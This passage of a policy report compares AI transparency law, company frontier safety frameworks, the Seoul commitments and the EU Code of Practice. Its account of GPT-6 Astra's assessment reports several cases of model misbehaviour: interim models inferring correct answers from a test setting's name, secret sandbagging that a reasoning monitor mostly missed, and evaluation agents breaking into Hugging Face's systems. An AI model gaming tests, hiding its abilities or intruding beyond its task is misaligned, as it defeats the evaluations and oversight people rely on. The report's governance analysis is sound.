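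Companies did comparatively well on the subject SB 53 covers, and Wan and colleagues found that they tended to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks. But they gave limited detail about their methods, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has seen the test questions in training may score well without having the ability being tested. These gaps limited what outsiders could do with the results. SB 53 requires a summary of results but does not address overlap or reproducibility, so a large developer could comply fully without fixing these problems. It also does not require information on models' environmental and wider social effects. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* found that all 13 companies shared little or nothing about these effects.

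Comparing one company's results with another's is also difficult. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that gathers test results from many sources and flags what they omit. When applied to 5,816 models and 101,843 results, the tool found systematic gaps, which arise partly because developers scatter results across model cards, leaderboards, papers and company blogs.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) grades the text of SB 53 against ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship, and finds only partial or vague alignment. Its main criticism is that the statute provides "disclosure of intent" where good governance needs demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. The criticism about demonstrated capabilities is slightly overstated, because paragraph (2) covers the results of assessments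 that a developer has done, but the one about verification is stronger. The analysis dates from January 11, 2026, ten days after the law took effect, so it doesn't cover how companies have reported since.

### Saving work or fixing the contents

The argument for deemed compliance is that it avoids duplication. Without paragraph (3), a company would publish a system card for researchers and customers and then a statutory report repeating part of it, and the two could become inconsistent. The benefit is probably small, and companies still face some new work. The law firm ZwillGen warns that existing model cards may need updating to be as detailed as SB 53 requires.

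Critics could object that the law makes the companies' own choice of contents the legal standard. That objection fits paragraphs (1) and (2) better than paragraph (3). The leading companies' cards already contained most of what paragraphs (1) and (2) list, while a card used under paragraph (3) must still include the required items.

A legal minimum could also make companies more likely to drop the voluntary parts of a card. A company that omits its bias tests or its description of training methods still complies with SB 53. The law may discourage voluntary disclosure even about catastrophic risk, the subject it regulates. A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty for a materially false or misleading statement about that risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Every additional sentence about it therefore carries some legal risk, and a cautious lawyer might advise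 publishing only the required summaries.

The European rules partly address this by letting the AI Office request information beyond the form when it needs it for its work, which matters most for companies that would otherwise disclose little. The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole code, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency duties. California's list of required contents stays the same until the legislature amends it.

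## Company safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The risk summaries in a Californian transparency report describe assessments that a large developer makes under its own safety framework. The information in them therefore depends on the framework, and above all on its capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards for any model that could help a science graduate make a biological weapon.

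In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to evaluate their models for severe risks. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which compares them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had helped invent this kind of framework.

### The first three frameworks

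METR began as ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. The 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credits METR with introducing the concept of such policies in 2023. Anthropic (2023) likewise wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, that its commitments followed the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, the Center's founder, were developing. The policy also mentioned government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. So the idea reached the companies from a research group close to them (Christiano had earlier worked at OpenAI), and governments had some part in it.

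Anthropic based the structure of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels, which specify the precautions laboratories should take with different pathogens. ASLs do the same for AI models. ASL-1 covers systems that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at this level.

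A model reached ASL-3 if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. For self-replication, Anthropic set a pass mark of 50 percent on a list of tasks. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to write the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model. Anthropic compared this work to building an airplane while flying it, and admitted that the task was harder than in biosafety, where the highest levels cover pathogens that already exist.

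Each level came with containment measures, mainly to prevent theft of the model, and deployment measures to prevent misuse after release. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it could not meet the requirements for a model's level. It loosened that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy, including that one.

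Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. The company called harm from broader social processes important but outside the policy's scope. SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but it covers only single incidents and so excludes much of the same diffuse harm. This is some evidence that lawmakers took the limit from the companies, though a legislature worried about disasters might have chosen it anyway.

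OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It rated each model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower in every category, and could keep developing it only if the rating was high or lower. The company's leadership made these decisions, and the board could reverse them. Version 2, published in April 2025, dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and kept only the High and Critical levels. At High, a model needs safeguards before release. At Critical, it also needs them during development.

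Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which uses "Critical Capability Levels". To set them, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe damage, and then the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests every time the effective computation behind its models grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

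### What the authors wanted from governments

Some people worried in 2023 that voluntary frameworks would give governments an excuse not to regulate. Christiano replied in an October post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, that he expected frameworks to make effective regulation more likely, and that he would have serious reservations about them if he expected the opposite. He didn't consider them sufficient, because even very good frameworks would leave some of the risk. He wrote that an enforced global pause on frontier development would reduce it further, but with major political and practical downsides.

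Anthropic's chief executive took a similar position at the British government's AI Safety Summit a week or so later. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023) presented such policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Amodei did not want governments to copy Anthropic's policy into law, because a first attempt was almost certainly flawed. He hoped that companies would improve on one another's versions and that governments would turn the best parts into a regime of testing and auditing, with outside oversight.

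Anthropic also openly offered its approach to others. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for the idea, the company wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. A year later, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it listed "exportable" as one of three qualities it wanted in the governance of AI risk.

California's SB 53 adopted the prototype but does not require outside evaluators. Anthropic's view of the problem in 2023 can't explain that gap, because its chief executive had asked governments for audits in a speech to their ministers. But the measures a company supports while a bill is being negotiated are better evidence of what it wants than a speech, which commits it to very little.

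### One threshold from start to finish

Most frameworks follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The company names a severe harm.
2. It describes the ability that would let a model cause the harm or help somebody else cause it.
3. It tests its models for that ability.
4. It compares the results with the threshold.
5. If a model has reached the threshold, the company adds the safeguards it promised.
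6. It decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue training it.

Capability thresholds are attractive partly because people who disagree about whether or when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what a company should do if it does.

OpenAI went through the whole procedure for severe cyberattacks in the summer of 2026 with its model GPT-6 Astra. Under the framework, a model's cyber ability is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, but none as Critical.

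On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for its model Astra. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and set up monitoring of the model's reasoning during training and testing.

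The tests took several more weeks. On ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI distrusted the result because the model could have learned about the old flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed V8 flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

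OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a chain of attacks that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded from this evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold. The threshold is defined in words, and OpenAI had not set an ExploitBench score that would count as Critical. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether success against one browser and one operating system, along with the benchmarks, was enough to show an ability against "many" critical systems. It decided that the evidence was enough, but a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued the opposite without obviously breaking its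 own rules.

The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and the model itself acting without permission. When OpenAI tested whether users could trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test was prompted by an incident that July in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks from the same evaluation and planted tempting targets around them. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

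OpenAI had also paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Because that pause followed an accident rather than a test result, it is weak evidence that thresholds alone make companies stop. The August pause on non-compliant Astra work is better evidence, because an evaluation triggered it.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI had judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the standard set by its framework. Outside organizations tested the model, but OpenAI itself decided both that Astra was Critical and that it was safe enough to release.

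### Twelve frameworks compared

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment with advisers from 30 countries, counted at least 12 companies with frameworks in November 2025, a number that had more than doubled during the year. METR listed the same 12 in December: the original three plus Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. By then 20 companies had made the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists six that had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek is not in the index.

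METR's comparison records which risks each framework covers. Grouped broadly, they come to the following totals.

| Risk | Frameworks out of 12 | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 | All except Cohere's |
| Cyberattack | 11 | All except Naver's; Cohere lists malware, and Anthropic had set no firm threshold |
| Automated AI research, self-replication or loss of human control | 8 | Not Meta's, G42's, Cohere's or Nvidia's |
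| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 | Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere's and Nvidia's |

The row on manipulation complicates the earlier finding that gaps in what companies tracked did not explain why Biden's executive order left out persuasive disinformation. By the time California passed SB 53 in September 2025, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked categories, and few other companies included it in theirs. The law's list of risks now matched what most companies tested for, except that some did not test for autonomy risks.

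The companies also differ in what they commit to. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only nine use capability thresholds, and only eight give conditions under which they would halt development. Seven commit to tests that draw out a model's full abilities. Less thorough tests can make a model look safer than it is.

xAI relies on numbers more than most. According to METR, it would release a model if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark that pressures models to lie. An outsider with access to the tests could check figures like these, which is a real advantage. But the biology figure measures how often the model refuses. It doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals, and that is the question a capability threshold asks.

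### What a threshold in words leaves to the company

In the framework versions that METR compared, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon base their biological weapons thresholds on how much a model would help someone, but none gives a figure for how much help is too much. Anthropic's threshold applies to a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. OpenAI's High threshold requires "meaningful" assistance to a novice, and Amazon's requires "material uplift" for a non-expert.

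Companies also have to choose a baseline to compare the model with. Amazon uses other public research and tools, such as internet search. OpenAI uses the tools that were available in 2021, so its baseline does not change as AI improves. In 2023, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". If a company could count its rivals' models as existing tools, each dangerous release would make the next one appear to add less danger.

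The next step is choosing the test. Astra's biology results are more informative than its cyber results because OpenAI set pass marks, which it calls "indicative thresholds", for the biology tests. For the High level, it used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and set most of the pass marks at about the 80th-percentile expert's score. Astra passed three of the four, so as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High.

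The result can depend on how the company scores the test. One of the four tests has 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge and a pass mark of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, but it refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer, because the model may know the answer it refuses to give, and this raised Astra's score to 90 percent. The rule made the model look more dangerous, though the words "meaningful assistance" did not require OpenAI to count refusals this way.

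OpenAI used four tests of biological design and prediction, three of them new, to assess whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology. It said pass marks for the new tests were difficult to set, and it based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four tests. OpenAI also retired two older tests. In one, some interim versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many answers were correct.

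Retiring a faulty test is good practice, and OpenAI published Astra's results on the old tests one last time, along with its reasons for retiring them. But a company that replaces tests and sets the cutoff scores for the new ones could, in principle, put off reaching a threshold indefinitely. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company was fixing a faulty test or delaying a threshold unless the company explained itself as fully as OpenAI did here.

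A safety margin has to allow for abilities that the tests miss. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or more training might bring out more. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a rough margin by counting a model as ASL-3 if it could reach the dangerous ability with further work costing less than 1 percent of its total training cost.

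A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch Astra sandbagging in secret. Because Astra was following instructions, the result does not show that it underperformed on its real evaluations, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

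The last decision is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no clear methods for setting acceptable levels of risk or for linking a model's capabilities to those levels, so a company's actions when a model reaches a threshold are often the only evidence of how much risk it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that many companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause, and do not specify who makes the final decision.

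SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their capability thresholds, but the law doesn't set any itself. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models, and one could announce a critical danger while the other reported nothing unusual. Both could be following their own frameworks and complying with the law.

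## Britain and the Seoul commitments

The British government endorsed company safety frameworks in October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic published its first one. Seven months later it helped persuade sixteen companies to promise to publish their own. Britain still had no statute on frontier models in October 2026.

According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), British ministers and parliamentary committees in the late 2010s mostly discussed bias, data protection and the power of large technology companies. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. In a 2022 policy paper, the government told regulators to put high-risk concerns ahead of hypothetical ones, and to regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology itself. The concept of "frontier AI" fitted this policy badly because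 it describes a category of technology, and most of the dangers people associated with it were still hypothetical.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made the policy look insufficient. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, using the Stanford term, and by September it had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Anderljung's paper on frontier regulation and the founding of the Frontier Model Forum both fell between those dates. Either may have influenced the new name, but the timing doesn't prove it. The taskforce soon became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government.

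The government also organised its summit at Bletchley Park, on November 1 and 2, around frontier AI, which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The phrase "wide variety of tasks" had appeared in the Frontier Model Forum's definition in July, and "match or exceed" is close to the wording that Google DeepMind's researchers and their colleagues used in May. Like the Forum, the government left danger out of the definition. It also compared models with the best of the day instead of setting a computing threshold, so a model drops out of the category as better ones appear, whereas a model covered by SB 53 stays covered permanently. It would be hard for a company to work out its legal duties from this definition, but in 2023 no legal duties depended on it.

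The UK government also consulted people beyond the companies. The outside reviewers of its summit discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), included Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of safety frameworks, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI.

### "Responsible capability scaling"

Before the summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies under nine headings. On October 27 the government released a guide to those headings, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The first was "responsible capability scaling", a name very close to that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), the government's announcement, called it a new framework that several companies were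 already putting into action. Six other headings came from promises that many leading companies had made in July, so at least seven of the nine covered things that companies were already doing or had promised to do.

The procedure was much the same as in the companies' frameworks, but officials wrote "risk thresholds" where Anthropic had described dangerous abilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a capability threshold describes what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold limits the danger directly. For example, a model must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals will cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler et al. consider risk thresholds more principled, but a company that used one would have to estimate small changes in the probability of events that may never have happened.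 The government's guide combined the two by defining thresholds in terms of harmful outcomes and linking them to abilities that a company could test for.

The government wanted more than the companies had offered on several points. It asked for thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached one. OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber ability would probably not meet that standard, because it referred to "many" critical systems without defining "many". The government also wanted companies to inform the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before releasing it. The guide included fraud, manipulation and bias among the harms to consider, a much broader range than the catastrophes that Anthropic's policy addressed.

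The UK government's guide was optional. The government described it as "a potential menu" and said that companies would be best placed to judge which practices applied to them. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not meet its own requirements, but the government suggested only that companies prepare to pause.

### What sixteen companies signed

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit, in Seoul, and on May 21, 2024 they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later.

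AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. Each company committed to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the following summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Under paragraph II, the company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explains how it chose them and gives examples. Under paragraph III, it describes the safeguards. Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep the risk below its thresholds. The remaining paragraphs cover investment, internal accountability, publication and outside involvement.

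The company sets the thresholds and assesses whether the remaining risk is below them, so the promise in paragraph IV is less absolute than it sounds. The company may also revise its whole approach later, as long as it publishes its reasons.

| Subject | British guide, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Severe misuse and loss of control, but also fraud, manipulation and bias | Severe risks; a separate pledge to research societal risks |
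| Form of threshold | Risk thresholds, with tests on which observers would agree | Capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or context; breaches should be possible to assess |
| When a model reaches a threshold | Inform the government, and again before release | Follow the company's own stated process |
| If safeguards fall short | Prepare to pause training or reduce access | Do not develop or deploy |
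| Outside checks | External verification, for example by independent audit | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" |
| Internal use | A stage that may need its own safeguards | No specific mention |

The Seoul text made the rule on deployment firmer and most of the other rules looser. SB 53 later included a similar compromise on outside checks.

The companies probably contributed to the loosening. CSIS thinks that the text likely reflects rounds of negotiation with them in the weeks before the summit. The drafts do not seem to be public, so it is hard to tell who asked for which words. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), states that the two governments "secured" the commitments, but in it South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, said that the companies had established them in collaboration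 with the governments. Anna Makanju of OpenAI compared the commitments to the Preparedness Framework that her company had adopted the year before. Ritchie and colleagues also report that they drew inspiration from the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written. The other thirteen companies in effect agreed to write similar documents.

The signatories did not all have the same dangers in mind. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, welcomed the industry's growing attention to disinformation, data security and bias. Cohere's framework later left out chemical and biological weapons.

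### The wording Britain could have used

On October 30, 2023, two days before Bletchley, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for AI developers under the Hiroshima Process. Britain, as a member, had therefore already agreed to another set of official terms. The code applies to "advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems. Its eleven actions include labelling AI-generated content and protecting personal data and intellectual property. The risks it lists include discrimination, loss of privacy and disinformation, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Under the code, companies should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, but they are not expected to set thresholds or decide in advance what they will do when a model reaches one.

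In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting scheme for the G7 code. Participating organizations answer the same questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. This makes companies easier to compare than under the Seoul commitments, where each company designs its own document. But the scheme relies on companies' own accounts, and a company can answer every question without committing to stop anything.

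Leaders at Seoul recognized both approaches. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, names both the G7 code and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so governments that later chose the frontier vocabulary had an alternative. One good reason to prefer the frontier vocabulary is that anyone can check whether a company has published a framework with thresholds, while it is much harder to check whether a company has respected democratic values. However, choosing it meant that discrimination, privacy and disinformation were mostly left out.

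### How well the companies kept the promise

The first deadline passed on February 10, 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had built a tracker that graded the sixteen original signatories on what they had published and, where there was evidence, on what they had done. It found that ten had failed to meet every component of the commitment, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The grades are the group's opinion, but whether a company has published a framework is a matter of fact. The group also found vague risk thresholds even at companies that had published frameworks.

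More signatories published their frameworks over the following months. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the signatories, by then twenty in total, had not published the framework they had promised. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. This is consistent with METR's list of twelve published frameworks, which leaves out IBM and Samsung.

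*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of the twelve published frameworks. It scored each on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Low scores are not surprising, because industries with decades of accidents to learn from set a demanding standard. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

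Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, a task close to what paragraph II of the Seoul text had asked for. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, so they could all lower their standards together. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like a chief risk officer's. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

These scores cover only the documents, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance. The other companies could still satisfy paragraph VIII by explaining that no outsider was involved.

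Evidence is mixed on whether companies have kept their strongest promise, not to deploy. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, and gave access only to vetted organizations. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul commitments but notes that no authority could have compelled it. Three months later, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on a new index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, whose reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on more than their frameworks, gave failing grades to the signatories xAI and Mistral AI and to DeepSeek, which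 never signed.

### Why Britain has no statute

The voluntary route suited the policy Britain already had. In its consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government continued to rely on existing regulators and mentioned that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported its approach. Their support gave ministers reason for confidence, but it was also to be expected from companies facing no new legal duties.

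According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four major developers had agreed around the Bletchley summit to let the government test models before release, but Politico reported the following April, before the Seoul summit, that three had yet to provide access. Governments can point to voluntary commitments when asked for a law, whether or not companies keep them. When the magazine asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

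Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called a general election the day after the Seoul announcement and lost it in July. The new Labour government had promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models, but had not yet done so a year later, when Ritchie and colleagues published their history. They describe a government trying to reduce AI's risks while using it for economic growth and better public services. They propose a flexible regulator, guided by broad principles, to oversee the most advanced AI development.

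Britain also has less leverage than its role at the summits suggests. It lacks the EU's large market and America's direct influence over the companies. Under the Seoul text, companies should take advice on thresholds from their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters. None of the original signatories had its headquarters in Britain. Google DeepMind is in London, but its parent company is American. A British law could still cover models sold in Britain, but ministers would have to consider whether companies might delay or withhold them there.

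These explanations overlap, and it is unclear how much each contributed. There is no sign of change since the summer. The government's AI update of September 7, 2026, lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

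## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

British ministers relied on companies to keep their promises. The EU passed a statute first, the AI Act of 2024, and the companies' safety concepts entered afterwards, through a code that explains how to comply with it. The Act itself is brief about the most capable models. As CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarizes it, Article 55(1) gives the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk four duties (the provider is the company that puts the model on the EU market):

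1. evaluate the model to find and reduce systemic risks
2. assess and mitigate those risks
3. track and report serious incidents
4. keep the model secure, both digitally and physically

The article does not mention safety frameworks, capability thresholds or outside evaluators. Article 53 covers general-purpose models more widely. Providers must document certain information for authorities or for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the Commission's summary in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

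Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice that fill in the detail. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, and the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that choose another way. The AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Commentators, including CSET and AI Frontiers in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), often say that following the Code earns a "presumption of conformity", but the Act reserves that presumption for formal European standards.

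### Drafting the Code

The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. Nine of them were responsible for the chapter on safety and security, including Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper that defined frontier models. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters wrote that the AI Office had chosen them for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests. They published the final version in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline and nine months after their appointment. Prović (2025) writes in *From Code to Compliance* that the whole process took eleven months and praises its openness, though she works at the AI Office, which ran it.

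More than 1,000 people from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and later surveys drew 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. The process also included working groups, meetings with member states and with the European Parliament, and separate workshops for model providers.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, complained in the spring of 2025 that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access. The drafters openly listed industry best practice and the providers' experience among the sources for their text. They had a reasonable case for holding the workshops, because the providers know what the tests cost and would have to carry out the measures. But a company that can explain its objections to a chair in a workshop probably has more influence than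 a rights group that fills in a survey.

The effect on the text is hard to trace. The third draft contained no performance indicators, and the drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version. Prović reports that earlier drafts had whistleblower provisions, while the final text refers to the EU's existing directive, which probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States. The final text also gives not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities as an example of a healthy risk culture, but this is weaker than a promise not to retaliate. These choices suited the companies, but that doesn't establish who asked for them. The drafters kept harmful manipulation on the main list of risks, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own tracked categories that April.

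### From safety framework to release

The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, and the first is to adopt a safety framework. Prović writes that this document mirrors the ones that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, but with more specific requirements. For example, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached, and explain its reasoning. It must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of its final approval. At least once a year after a release, the company reviews whether its framework is still adequate and records any failure to follow it.

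Before a release, the company goes through a full assessment. Suppose its new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company first writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to attack hospitals. It collects information from outside the model, such as data on past attacks and rival models' abilities, then runs tests that aim to bring out the model's full abilities. It uses this evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number.

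The company then compares the result with its "systemic risk tiers", the Code's version of capability thresholds. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, the tiers must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as it stood when the company assessed GPT-6 Astra, seems to fall short of the last requirement in cybersecurity, because Astra had reached Critical, the framework's highest level. On a plain reading of the Code, OpenAI would need a higher level for Europe, unless it has already added one.

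The company must leave a safety margin, because tests may miss abilities and users may get around safeguards. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, or recall it if it is already on the market, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company still decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET argues that setting the criteria in advance prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release, but that seems too strong, since a company can update its framework. It would have to record how and why it made the change, and the AI Office would see the record. AI Frontiers would like future rules to set the limits themselves, as American aviation regulators do when they require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. It concedes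 that such limits would be difficult to define for every AI risk at present.

The chapter's wording also leaves part of the standard to the industry. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best. They define the "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, and many of the testing duties require at least the state of the art. An official could therefore ask for more than companies usually do, but would need enough expertise to argue about where the research frontier is.

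### Reports, outside evaluators and deadlines

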